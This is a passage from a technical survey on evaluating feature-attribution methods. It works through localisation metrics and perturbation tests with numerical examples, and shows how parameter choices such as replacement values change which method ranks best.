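Like rank accuracy, AUC-PR depends only on the order of the scores, but it uses the whole ranking rather than only the top K. Mistakes near the top lower the score most. Baer's package for time series offers all of these metrics except IoU. It also includes AUC-ROC, which in this setting is the probability that a random feature in the mask scores higher than a random feature outside it, and the mean absolute difference between heatmap and mask. The mean difference compares scores with the mask's zeros and ones,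 so it also depends on how the researcher scales the heatmap.

### Two heatmaps that the metrics rank differently

Suppose a series has ten time points and the mask covers points 4 to 6, so N is 10 and K is 3. Two attribution methods produce these heatmaps:

B = (0, 6, 0, 5, 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0)

C = (2, 2, 2, 6, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 0)

Heatmap B covers the whole mask, but it misses in the pointing game because its peak is at point 2, outside the mask. Heatmap C hits because its peak is at point 4, inside the mask, even though its values at the other two mask points are lower than at most background points.

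Mass accuracy reverses the order. B has 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 of its 18 units of attribution inside the mask, or 0.67, while C has 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 of 20, or 0.40. B also scores higher on rank accuracy. Its three highest points are 2, 4 and 5, two of which are in the mask, so it scores 2/3. C scores 1/3 because its highest point, 4, is in the mask, but the six points tied for second place are all outside it.

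In B, the three mask points rank 2nd, 3rd and 4th, with precisions of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Each adds a third of the recall, so the AUC-PR is the average of the three precisions, 0.64. In C, one mask point ranks first, with a precision of 1. The other two are selected together after the six tied background points, which brings the total to nine points and the precision to 3/9. The AUC-PR is 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 1/3 = 0.56.

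With IoU, whether B or C scores higher depends on the threshold. A threshold at 20% of the peak selects points 2, 4, 5 and 6 in B, for a score of 3/4. In C it selects seven points, only one of them in the mask, for a score of 1/9. A threshold at 70% of the peak selects points 2 and 4 in B, for a score of 1/4, and only point 4 in C, for a score of 1/3.

| Metric | Heatmap B | Heatmap C |
|---|---|---|
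| Pointing game | miss | hit |
| Mass accuracy | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| IoU, threshold at 20% of the peak | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| IoU, threshold at 70% of the peak | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| AUC-PR | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| AUC-ROC | 0.86 | 0.43 |

Heatmap C is better for a reader who checks only the brightest point, and B is better for one who wants to know which stretch of the curve mattered. The pointing game is very coarse for a single explanation, since it scores it only as right or wrong, but it becomes informative when averaged over many inputs.

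### Mask size and the chance level

If a heatmap's scores are in random order, its expected pointing-game accuracy, mass accuracy and rank accuracy all equal K/N, the share of the input that the mask covers, also called the prevalence. In the ten-point example, K/N is 0.30, so C's rank accuracy of 0.33 is barely better than chance. In CLEVR-XAI, the mask for a question about one object covers 428 of 16,384 pixels on average, so chance is about 0.026. A mass accuracy of 0.40 would therefore be poor in the ten-point example but far above chance for these CLEVR-XAI questions.

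The chance level of AUC-PR is also close to the prevalence. The usual correction is

corrected AUC-PR = (AUC-PR − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence),

which makes a perfect heatmap score 1 and a heatmap with the same score everywhere score 0. B gets (0.64 − 0.30) / 0.70 = 0.48 and C gets 0.37. The correction lets a researcher compare results from masks of different sizes.

In very short series, the correction doesn't fully remove the chance level. A random order sometimes puts a mask point first, which gives a precision of 1 at that step. With three of ten points in the mask, random orders average an AUC-PR of 0.45, compared with a prevalence of 0.30, so C's corrected score makes its 0.56 look better than it is. With 30 of 200 points in the mask, as in the curves with peaks and valleys, random orders average 0.17 and the prevalence is 0.15, a difference small enough to ignore.

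Chance matters most when the mask is a box. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) draws the smallest upright box around the object in each photograph. These boxes cover 59% of the picture on average, and a random point scored a hit 61% of the time. A pointing-game accuracy of 0.65 would therefore be barely above chance. For its main results, the benchmark instead uses the share of attribution inside an exact outline of the object. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which compares attribution methods on photographs, also prefers exact outlines, because a box gives credit for attribution on any background it encloses.

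Some versions of the pointing game count a near miss as a hit if it falls within a tolerance margin. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) uses a margin of 15 pixels, the default in the software package TorchRay. A margin is reasonable if the heatmap is blurred or the annotation is imprecise, but it raises the chance level. For example, in a CLEVR-XAI picture, a round object of 428 pixels has a radius of about 12 pixels. Adding 15 pixels on every side would enlarge the target to more than 2,200 pixels and raise the chance level from 2.6% to about 14%. In the ten-point example, a margin of two points would turn B's miss into a hit.

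### From raw scores to a heatmap

Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the class. The mass accuracy formula can then give a value above 1, which is impossible for a share. For example, if a heatmap has one score of 4 inside the mask, one of −3 outside it and zeros everywhere else, the formula gives 4 / (4 − 3) = 4. Setting negative scores to zero gives a mass accuracy of 1, and taking absolute values gives 4/7. Absolute values make sense if the mask is meant to include everything the model used, since evidence against a class also affects the output. If the mask covers only evidence for the class, it makes sense to set negative scores to zero instead.

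Colour pictures raise a similar problem because each pixel has separate scores for red, green and blue. Suppose these are 3, −3 and 0. Their sum is 0, the largest absolute value is 3, and the sum of squares is 18, so the pixel can look irrelevant or important depending on how the scores are combined. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the channels and tried ten ways. Sums of squares gave the best mass accuracy, and the largest absolute value gave the best rank accuracy.

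Squaring removes the sign and also gives high scores more weight. If we square the two ten-point heatmaps, B's mass accuracy falls from 0.67 to 50/86 = 0.58, while C's rises from 0.40 to 38/62 = 0.61. C now scores higher than B, although squaring positive scores preserves their order within each heatmap. Rank accuracy and AUC-PR depend only on that order, so they stay the same. With three colour channels, the order can change too, because the squares are added up across channels.

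Ties especially affect sparse and blocky heatmaps. If a heatmap gives point 4 a score of 9 and every other point zero, its top three are point 4 and any two of the nine tied points. The rank accuracy can then be anything from 1/3 to 1, depending on how the software orders equal scores. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, used a method whose heatmaps contained only zeros and ones, so no single point was highest. To play the pointing game, they added up heatmaps of several sizes and blurred the sum, which means their score depends on the blurring as well as the method.

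Tied pixel scores can also decide a comparison. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had the best pointing-game accuracy on a vision transformer, at 0.961. Its heatmaps give a single score to each patch of neighbouring pixels, so its pixels tie, and the test counted a hit if any pixel in the highest-scored patch lay on the object. When the test instead used one random pixel from that patch, KernelSHAP fell below a method that had scored 0.855. Its mass accuracy was 0.565, compared with 0.711 for the best method.

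### The CLEVR-XAI comparison

Arras and colleagues used mass accuracy and rank accuracy to compare attribution methods on a network trained to answer questions about the rendered scenes. The network was small by today's standards, with four convolutional layers to process the picture, and it correctly answered 98.2% of the questions about a single object. They shrank each mask to the network's input size of 128 × 128 pixels and counted every pixel the object touched as part of the mask, which enlarged the masks slightly.

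They scored only questions the network had answered correctly, since a wrong answer can make the mask wrong. In one example, the network answered that a yellow rubber ball was brown, and the heatmaps suggest that it had based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead. Every method got a mass accuracy of zero, even though the heatmaps were probably right about what the network had used.

The methods differ mainly in how they trace the output back to the pixels. SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the real one. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet pass only positive signals back through certain layers. Excitation Backprop is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that uses only positive contributions. Grad-CAM weights the feature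 maps in the last convolutional layer and enlarges the result to the size of the image, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this by the Guided Backprop heatmap.

| Method | Mass accuracy, one object | Rank accuracy, one object | Mass accuracy, large objects only | Mass accuracy, mask of all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
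| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
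| Chance | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06–0.12 | 0.16 |

LRP scored highest on both metrics for single objects, and Deconvnet and Grad-CAM scored lowest. The order in between is less stable. On objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients. With a mask of all objects in the scene, Integrated Gradients matched LRP, because the attribution it placed outside the target was mostly on other objects. Scores in the last column are higher because the wider mask is easier to overlap, and they don't show whether a method picked out the right object.

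The choice of mask also affects scores on the complex questions. From the narrowest of the four masks to the widest, mass accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.96 for LRP and from 0.67 to 0.97 for Integrated Gradients. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, so it holds despite some uncertainty about which objects the network used, but the size of the gaps between methods depends on the mask.

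These are best-case scores, because Arras and colleagues tried different settings and ways of combining the colour channels for each method, then reported the combination that scored highest on the same questions. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 with the average colour as its reference picture, but only 0.27 with the originally recommended black one. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with its recommended settings. A user without masks cannot tune a method this way, so methods with many settings score higher in this comparison than they would in practice.

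Grad-CAM's low scores may come more from its coarse resolution than from highlighting the wrong object. The network's last convolutional layer has 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 330 pixels of the picture. The average small target has 189 pixels, so even a heatmap centred on the right object would spill over its edges. For large objects, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55. In *Playing the Network Backward*, Grad-CAM-family methods were among the leaders in the pointing game on two convolutional networks. That test used photographs and did not penalise heatmaps for spilling over an object's edges.

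Arras and colleagues note that their ranking contradicts earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues, who in 2018 randomised networks' weights and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Guided Backprop failed that test and Grad-CAM passed. One possible explanation is that Guided Backprop outlines whatever is in the picture, whether or not the network used it. Wang and colleagues describe how such a method could highlight a husky that a model mistook for a wolf because of the snow behind it.

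Outlining alone cannot explain Guided Backprop's result on CLEVR-XAI, though. It placed 72% of its attribution on objects and 58% on the target, so the target received about four fifths of the attribution on objects. The target makes up 16% of the object pixels on average, so a method that outlined all objects evenly would have given it only about a sixth. The heatmaps must therefore have depended on the question. The two results are compatible because the heatmaps could still be insensitive to other parts of the network, which is what the randomisation test examined.

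### Later results

For a vision transformer tested on photographs, *Playing the Network Backward* reports mass accuracies of 0.41 for the plain gradient, 0.52 for SmoothGrad and 0.64 for a version of LRP. These three methods rank in the same order in CLEVR-XAI. The settings for the photograph test were chosen on separate validation images, which reduces the advantage of methods with many settings. But the masks outline only objects, and the network may have used other parts of the image too. When the paper's own method was adjusted to spread attribution more widely, its mass accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.46, although the wider heatmaps also highlighted the objects' surroundings. If the network used those surroundings, as the paper says, the mask penalised a correct part of the heatmap.

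*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) reused the CLEVR-XAI images but changed both the task and the network, so the experiment is not a replication. The network decided whether metal or rubber objects dominated a scene, and it was right 91.5% of the time. The mask covered all objects, which made up 16.2% of the pixels. The methods' mass accuracy ranged from 0.149 to 0.169, so none scored much higher than a random heatmap, which scored 0.154.

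The other two metrics, pointing-game accuracy and IoU, ranked the methods differently. Integrated Gradients had the best pointing-game accuracy, 0.290 against 0.158 for a random heatmap, but its IoU of 0.109 was below the random 0.130. SmoothGrad had the best IoU, 0.179, but did worse than random in the pointing game. Katakam reports that a new method, AGOP-Weighted, beat Integrated Gradients by 18% on IoU, but its score of 0.129 was about the same as random. A related method that produces the same heatmap for every picture reached 0.149, which shows how much marking the usual location of objects can raise IoU.

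These results are little evidence for or against the earlier ranking, because a network can often identify the dominant material from a few of the objects, and a correct heatmap would then leave most of the mask empty. They do show why a localisation score should be compared with that of a random heatmap, since the 18% improvement no longer looks convincing after that comparison.

Researchers who use localisation therefore have to choose a metric and a mask, decide how to treat signs and channels, and sometimes set a threshold or a margin. Perturbation involves more choices, starting with how to alter the input. With localisation, anyone with the stored heatmaps and masks can recompute the scores using a different metric or threshold and check whether the ranking changes.

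## Running a perturbation test

Most perturbation tests follow the same steps, and almost every step involves a choice.

### The procedure

1. Rank the features by attribution score. In colour pictures, each pixel first needs a single score. *FRInGe* (2026) takes the largest absolute value across the three channels, while *MambaLIFT* (2026) takes the absolute value of their sum.
2. Divide the input into groups of features to alter together. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used squares of 9 × 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the picture. Smaller groups give a more detailed curve but require more runs of the model.
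3. Choose the order. Most-relevant-first starts with the highest-scored group and least-relevant-first with the lowest.
4. Choose the replacement value. Common options are zero, the average, random noise and a blurred copy of the input. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022) fills each window of the heart signal with that window's own mean, which erases the detail of the wave but keeps the typical shape of the signal.
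5. Alter the next group, leave the earlier groups altered, and record the model's output. This is usually the probability of the class that the model predicted for the original input, or the logit, which is the score before its conversion to a probability. Some researchers record accuracy over many inputs instead. If the replacement is random, they repeat the test and average the results.
6. Repeat step 5 until a chosen stopping point. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the picture. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) goes on to 90%, and other studies alter every pixel.
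7. Reduce the curve of recorded outputs to a single number.

The most-relevant-first version is called pixel flipping, because the earliest tests used pictures with binary pixels and removed a pixel by switching its value.

### From a curve to a score

Let f(x₀) be the output for the original input and f(xₖ) the output after k steps. For pixel flipping, Samek and colleagues average the fall in output over all L steps, counting the original input as step 0. They call this the area over the perturbation curve:

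AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ (f(x₀) − f(xₖ)), for k from 0 to L.

If the output starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2, the AOPC is (0 + 0.45 + 0.65 + 0.75)/4 = 0.46. A higher value means the output fell faster.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two related metrics, deletion and insertion. Deletion is the area under the most-relevant-first curve, so lower is better. In the example, it is the average output, (0.95 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2)/4 ≈ 0.49. The deletion score and the AOPC add up to the original output of 0.95, so with the same settings both metrics rank heatmaps for one input identically.

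Insertion starts from a blank or blurred input and restores features from the highest score down. A good heatmap should make the output rise quickly, so a larger area under the output curve is better. If the replacement value is the same, insertion produces the same altered inputs as removing the lowest-scored features first, but in reverse order. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the area under one of these curves then determines the area under the other, so insertion is a least-relevant-first test. But Petsiuk and colleagues replaced pixels with a constant for deletion and with a blurred copy for insertion, so their two metrics differ in replacement value as well as order.

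The first steps strongly influence both scores (*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, 2021). These steps produce inputs close to the original in deletion and close to the blank or blurred input in insertion. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion is preferable for this reason, and sharp heatmaps tend to do better on deletion while spread-out ones tend to do better on insertion.

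The degradation score combines the two orders by measuring the area, or average gap, between their curves. According to *Restricting the Flow* (2020), the most-relevant-first curve is not enough because networks are sensitive to subtle changes, so changing a region can disrupt the output even if the region contains no meaningful information. The least-relevant-first curve stays high if the remaining features are sufficient for the classification. If the outputs after three steps are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in least-relevant-first order, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in most-relevant-first order, the gaps are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score is 1.3/3 = 0.43. Samek and colleagues, who defined the same gap in 2015, also count the original input, where the gap is zero, which would give 1.3/4 = 0.325.

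*Restricting the Flow* rescales the outputs so that 1 is the average for original pictures and 0 is the average for fully altered ones. Random heatmaps scored 0.000, as expected, because the reverse of a random order is also random. The AOPC has no fixed chance level, so Samek and colleagues reported it relative to a random order.

### Scores that use the size of the attributions

The metrics above depend only on the order of the features, but faithfulness correlation also depends on the size of their attribution scores. The researcher draws many random groups of n features, replaces the values in each group in turn, and measures the fall in the model's output. The metric is the correlation between these falls and the groups' total attributions. Sensitivity-n is the same calculation with zero as the replacement value, repeated for different group sizes.

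Infidelity, a stricter measure than correlation, treats the attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change and averages the squared error of that prediction over many random alterations. Doubling every attribution score leaves the correlation unchanged but usually changes the infidelity. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* also covers two metrics for tabular data, PGI and PGU. PGI is the average absolute change in output after adding noise to the highest-ranked features, and PGU is the same quantity for the remaining features. A good attribution should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

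An attribution method has an advantage if it alters the input in the same way as the metric. Occlusion, for example, covers one square at a time and uses the drop in output as that square's score. In *Restricting the Flow*, occlusion with 8 × 8 squares had a perfect Sensitivity-n for small n when the test altered squares of the same size, because the heatmap already contained the measurements the test repeated.

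### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

With text, researchers often take the highest-scored words as the explanation and run the model twice, once without those words and once with nothing else:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words only)

Here p is the probability of the class predicted for the full text. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. If p is 0.9 for a full film review, 0.5 without its top words and 0.8 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.4 and sufficiency is 0.1.

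Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens (words or pieces of words). They also divide comprehensiveness by the fall in probability when the whole input is replaced with zeros. If comprehensiveness is 0.4 and the zeros lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the normalised value is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. They point out that two attributions with the same top two words get the same score at that length, even if they rank those words in opposite orders.

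Deletion and insertion also work for text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) alters 5% of the tokens at each of 20 steps and records how often the predicted label flips. Because the score measures flips, a high score is good for deletion and bad for insertion, the reverse of the usual reading.

### The inference and its conditions

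Petsiuk and colleagues base deletion on the idea that removing the cause of a decision will force the model to change it. Researchers also infer the reverse, that if the output changes, the removed features helped cause the original decision. Both inferences depend on what the alteration does to the input. Samek and colleagues say that an ideal alteration removes information, introduces no spurious structure and keeps the input close to real data.

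The first condition fails when the replacement leaves the information in place. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) note in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that setting pixels to zero does not change a black background. Blurring a small region may also have little effect, because a good classifier can infer the missing detail from the blurred region and its surroundings. In both cases, a feature the model uses can appear irrelevant.

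The second condition fails when the replacement adds new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if an oval region is restored onto a plain canvas, a classifier may label it a balloon. The same can happen with the curves that contain a peak or a valley. If a curve runs at a height of about 4, setting any stretch of it to zero creates a deep valley, so the output for "peak" may fall no matter which stretch the researcher removes.

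The third condition fails when the altered input is out-of-distribution. Training constrains a model's outputs much less on inputs unlike the training data, so the model has to extrapolate when given a photograph full of grey squares or a sentence without its main words. Zhao and Aletras think a model is unlikely to process such a sentence in the same way as the full one. The curve does not show whether the output fell because the altered input was out-of-distribution or because it lost features that mattered.

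Comparing a heatmap with a random order does not fully solve this problem, because different orders produce different kinds of unusual input. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, masking random pixels lowered an image classifier's output faster than masking the pixels that Grad-CAM scored highest. This is probably because random masking damages the whole picture at once, while Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps concentrate the damage in a few areas. The faster drop therefore does not show that the random order was more correct.

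Removing pixels can also mislead a network while the picture still looks normal to people. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) removed pixels from a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog in the order given by Integrated Gradients, and filled the gaps using the surrounding picture. Removing 10% of the pixels eliminated most of the network's score for the breed, although the dog looked almost intact. They describe the result as an adversarial example, an input whose visible content clearly disagrees with the network's output. The heatmap had correctly identified pixels that strongly affected the output, but it had missed some relevant parts of the dog, and the score curve flattened after its steep start.

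The conditions also conflict. Grey squares remove more information than blur does, but they add sharp edges and look less like real photographs. Some researchers make altered inputs familiar to the model by retraining it on them, but this creates other problems.

### Correct rankings with misleading curves

Even if the alteration meets all three conditions, the perturbation curve can misrepresent a correct ranking. This can happen when features are redundant, as when a network can identify a bird by either its beak or its tail. Suppose an input curve has two identical peaks and three stretches of background, and the model's output for "peak" is 0.9 if at least one peak is present and 0.1 otherwise. A correct heatmap ranks both peaks above the background. Removing the first peak leaves the output at 0.9, so after one step the heatmap looks no better than one that marks only background. The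 output falls to 0.1 only after the second peak is removed.

The least-relevant-first curve has the opposite weakness. A heatmap that ranks one peak first and the other last misses half of the evidence, but the output still stays at 0.9 until the final step, as it does with the correct heatmap. The most-relevant-first curve distinguishes the two heatmaps, because the output falls after two steps with the correct one and only after five with the other. *Restricting the Flow* notes that photographs with several objects of the same kind contain such redundant evidence.

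Interactions between features cause a different problem, because they can make comprehensiveness higher for an attribution that puts the individually weakest features first. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a model with four on-off features and an output of 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so an attribution with these scores is exactly right about the individual effects. Switching off the two features it scores highest lowers the output by 14, while switching off the other two lowers it by 19.

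Sufficiency is best for yet another attribution. The output is 1 with only the first two features on, and 7 with only the second and third on. Infidelity is best for the attribution that matches each feature's individual effect, if the test alters one feature at a time. The three metrics rank the attributions differently because they measure different effects of the same features.

When features interact, there may be no ranking that is best at every step. Møller and colleagues show that such a ranking exists if the best set of n features to keep is always contained in the best set of n + 1. If feature 1 is the best single feature but features 2 and 3 are the best pair, no ranking can have both the best feature first and the best pair as its top two.

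Probabilities can also hide large contributions because they level off near 1. Suppose a model with two classes adds contributions of 3, 3 and 2 to get a logit of 8, or a probability of 0.9997. Removing the features in order of contribution, largest first, lowers the logit to 5, 2 and 0, and the probability to 0.993, 0.88 and 0.50. The first feature lowers the probability by less than 0.01 and the last by 0.38, although the first contributed more. Recording logits would solve the problem in this example.

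The model's response to a single feature can also level off, and recording a different output does not fix this. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, the output is 1 − e^(−5x), and x is 1. Replacing x with 0 lowers the output from 0.993 to 0, but replacing it with 0.5 lowers the output only to 0.918. A mild alteration, such as light blur or a little noise, could therefore make the feature look almost irrelevant.

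### Why the test is popular

Researchers can run a perturbation test on any model and dataset because it doesn't require annotations. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that avoiding annotations also makes the test fairer to the model. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, a correct heatmap highlights the road, so it can score well in a deletion test but not against a box around the car.

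The test requires a working model and many runs of it. Samek and colleagues used 5,040 pictures, 100 steps and 10 repetitions, which comes to about five million altered pictures for each heatmap method. Two such configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. The score also depends on how well the model works. When Samek and colleagues tested a network at different stages of training, the AOPC of its heatmaps tended to rise with its accuracy, and they suggested that heatmap quality could help assess networks. A higher AOPC for one model than for another therefore doesn't by itself show that its heatmaps are more correct.

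Without a ground truth, researchers also cannot directly check which settings are right. Wickstrøm and colleagues count at least three parameters in perturbation-based metrics, compared with one or none in most localisation metrics. Researchers usually follow earlier studies when setting these parameters, but those studies differ in the settings they use.

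## How parameter choices change perturbation scores

Changing only the replacement value can reverse the order in which a perturbation test ranks two heatmaps, even for a model as simple as f = 3a + b. For the input a = 1, b = 5, the model outputs 8. If the replacement value is zero, removing b first gives outputs of 8, 3 and 0, while removing a first gives 8, 5 and 0. The output falls faster with b first, so a heatmap that ranks b above a gets the better deletion score. If each feature is instead replaced with its average over the dataset, say 0 for a and 4 for b, removing a first gives 8, 5 and 4, while removing b first gives 8, 7 and 4. The heatmap that ranks a above b then gets the better score.

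Both results are right. Compared with zero, b adds 5 to the output and a adds 3. Compared with the averages, a still adds 3, but b adds only 1 because it is only 1 above its usual value. To explain why this input scores higher than a typical one, a researcher needs the comparison with the averages, but a reader can't tell from a deletion score alone which comparison was used.

In a linear model, replacing a feature xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight. The best deletion order runs from the largest drop to the smallest. If no weight is zero, any order can be made the best by choosing the right replacement values. Researchers choose from a few common values, but the example shows that zero and the average are enough to produce a disagreement.

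Perturbation scores depend on the test's protocol, which includes the replacement value, the size of the groups, the order of removal and other settings. Researchers could agree on a protocol, but that would not make it the right one. Scores also depend on the input's class and the model. A replacement value can disrupt predictions for one class but not another, and a protocol that suits one network may not suit another.

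### What the best ranking is for a linear model

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove which attribution methods get the best deletion score on a linear model. They first consider replacing removed features with zero. With d features, the feature removed first is missing from all d altered inputs, the next from d − 1, and the last from one. Removing features in decreasing order of their contributions wᵢxᵢ therefore gives the lowest sum of outputs. The proof uses the rearrangement inequality. If the numbers in two lists are multiplied in pairs, the sum of the products is largest when both lists are in the same order.

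Any method that sorts the features by wᵢxᵢ is optimal here. On a linear model, these methods include gradient × input, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and RISE, which scores a pixel by the average output over random masks that leave it visible.

Picard and colleagues then consider a test that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each feature instead of setting it to zero. The number averages ½, so altering feature i changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, regardless of xᵢ. The best order now depends only on the weights. They conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal because both return the weights.

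This proof has a sign error. Adding a positive number to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the deletion score is lowest when the features with the smallest weights are altered first, which is the reverse of the gradient's order. In the example, altering a first gives average outputs of 8, 9.5 and 10, and altering b first gives 8, 8.5 and 10. The gradient's order would be best if the noise lay between −1 and 0, and every order would tie if the noise averaged zero. The broader conclusion still holds. Setting features to zero and adding noise favor different ways of sorting the features, so no method can be best at both on every input.

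### Deletion and insertion on photographs

To see how much this matters for deep networks, Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, with over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet. They used 11 replacement values. Some fill the removed pixels with a single colour, such as black, a random colour, or the average colour of the dataset or picture. Others fill them with noise, shuffle pixels across the picture or within a small area, or scramble part of the picture's frequency spectrum.

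The ranking of methods by deletion score changed greatly with the replacement value, while the ranking by insertion score was much steadier. On a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was just as unstable as on the ResNet, and the insertion ranking was somewhat less steady.

The steady ranking may not be a good reason to prefer insertion. The insertion rankings may agree because they all reflect how the network handles nearly blank pictures, which is weak evidence of what it used in the original. A method scores well on insertion if its top pixels quickly move the network away from its response to the blank starting picture. Picard and colleagues also measured how far each altered picture was from the nearest training picture in the network's internal representation. By this measure, out-of-distribution pictures contributed on average about 80% of the insertion score but only about 20%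 of the deletion score.

Deletion has the opposite weakness. Most of its score comes from pictures closer to the training data, but the score depends on how well the replacement removes information. Picard and colleagues found that replacements that removed more information, measured by the fall in the network's logits, also pushed the pictures further out of distribution. None of the 11 replacements both removed information well and kept the pictures close to the distribution. When they gave the ResNet pictures containing only replacement values, it still confidently predicted a class for most of them, so a patch that looks empty to a person can be evidence for some class.

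Filling the removed area with realistic content can also distort the test, because the new content may restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that relies on snow to tell huskies from wolves. If a heatmap correctly marks the snow, an image generator that fills the area from its surroundings will put snow back, and the output will hardly change. If a heatmap marks the animal, the generator may replace it with more snow. The test then cannot confirm which heatmap is correct.

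### Choosing settings that favour a method

Wickstrøm and colleagues show how easily a different replacement changes which attribution method scores best. They compared three methods on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digit images, using the area under the most-relevant-first curve, where lower is better.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Plain gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
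| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

The plain gradient ranks first with uniform noise, but switching to blur moves LRP from last place to first. Both replacements are common in published work, so a researcher could report either column without raising suspicion.

They then asked how far someone could push a result by deliberately choosing settings. They count three or more free parameters in a perturbation-based metric: how many pixels to alter at each step, what to replace them with, how to turn the curve into a score, and often how to normalise the attributions. They kept the area as the score and varied the rest over values common in the literature. They used three numbers of pixels per step and three replacements (normally distributed noise, uniform noise and blur), each with and without normalisation, which gives 18 settings. Standardising the attributions of one picture does not change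 their order, so normalising should make little difference to this metric unless the software also drops the signs.

On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, 18 settings were enough to make each of the three methods win.

| Settings | LRP | Plain gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour the plain gradient | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
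| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The plain gradient and KernelSHAP each lead by only about 0.4, so the two are nearly tied. The change for LRP is more serious, because it is the best method under the usual settings but is more than 6 points behind in the other two cases.

The scores are comparable only within a row, because the area seems to grow with the number of steps. These pictures have 784 pixels, so groups of 14 pixels give 56 steps and groups of 56 give 14. The number of steps probably also explains part of why Wickstrøm and colleagues could lower LRP's score on MNIST from 25.20 to 7.86 by choosing the best settings for LRP alone. The heatmaps were the same, so the raw score means little without the settings that produced it.

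They could not make every method win on every dataset. In their comparisons, KernelSHAP never came first on MNIST, and the plain gradient always came first on ImageNet and on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. But the gradient also had the worst average rank of the three methods over all 18 settings on both of those datasets, which suggests that it lost under settings they did not list. Their search looked for the largest difference between the favoured method's score and the sum of the others' scores, so it was not guaranteed to find a setting in which the favoured method wins.

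Two honest research groups can each take their parameters from a respectable earlier paper and still recommend different methods.

### Which features go first

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) gave an early warning about the order of removal. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods on its 10,000 test pictures. As a control, they added an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in the picture without using the network. They altered up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture, one at a time.

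In most-relevant-first order, gradient × input scored best when replacing pixels with the dataset average, and SHAP scored best when replacing them with random colours. In least-relevant-first order, the ranking was the same for both replacements but the opposite of the most-relevant-first one. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP, scored best, and gradient × input scored worst. The edge detector is a control that uses no information about the network, so it should not score best in a test of correctness.

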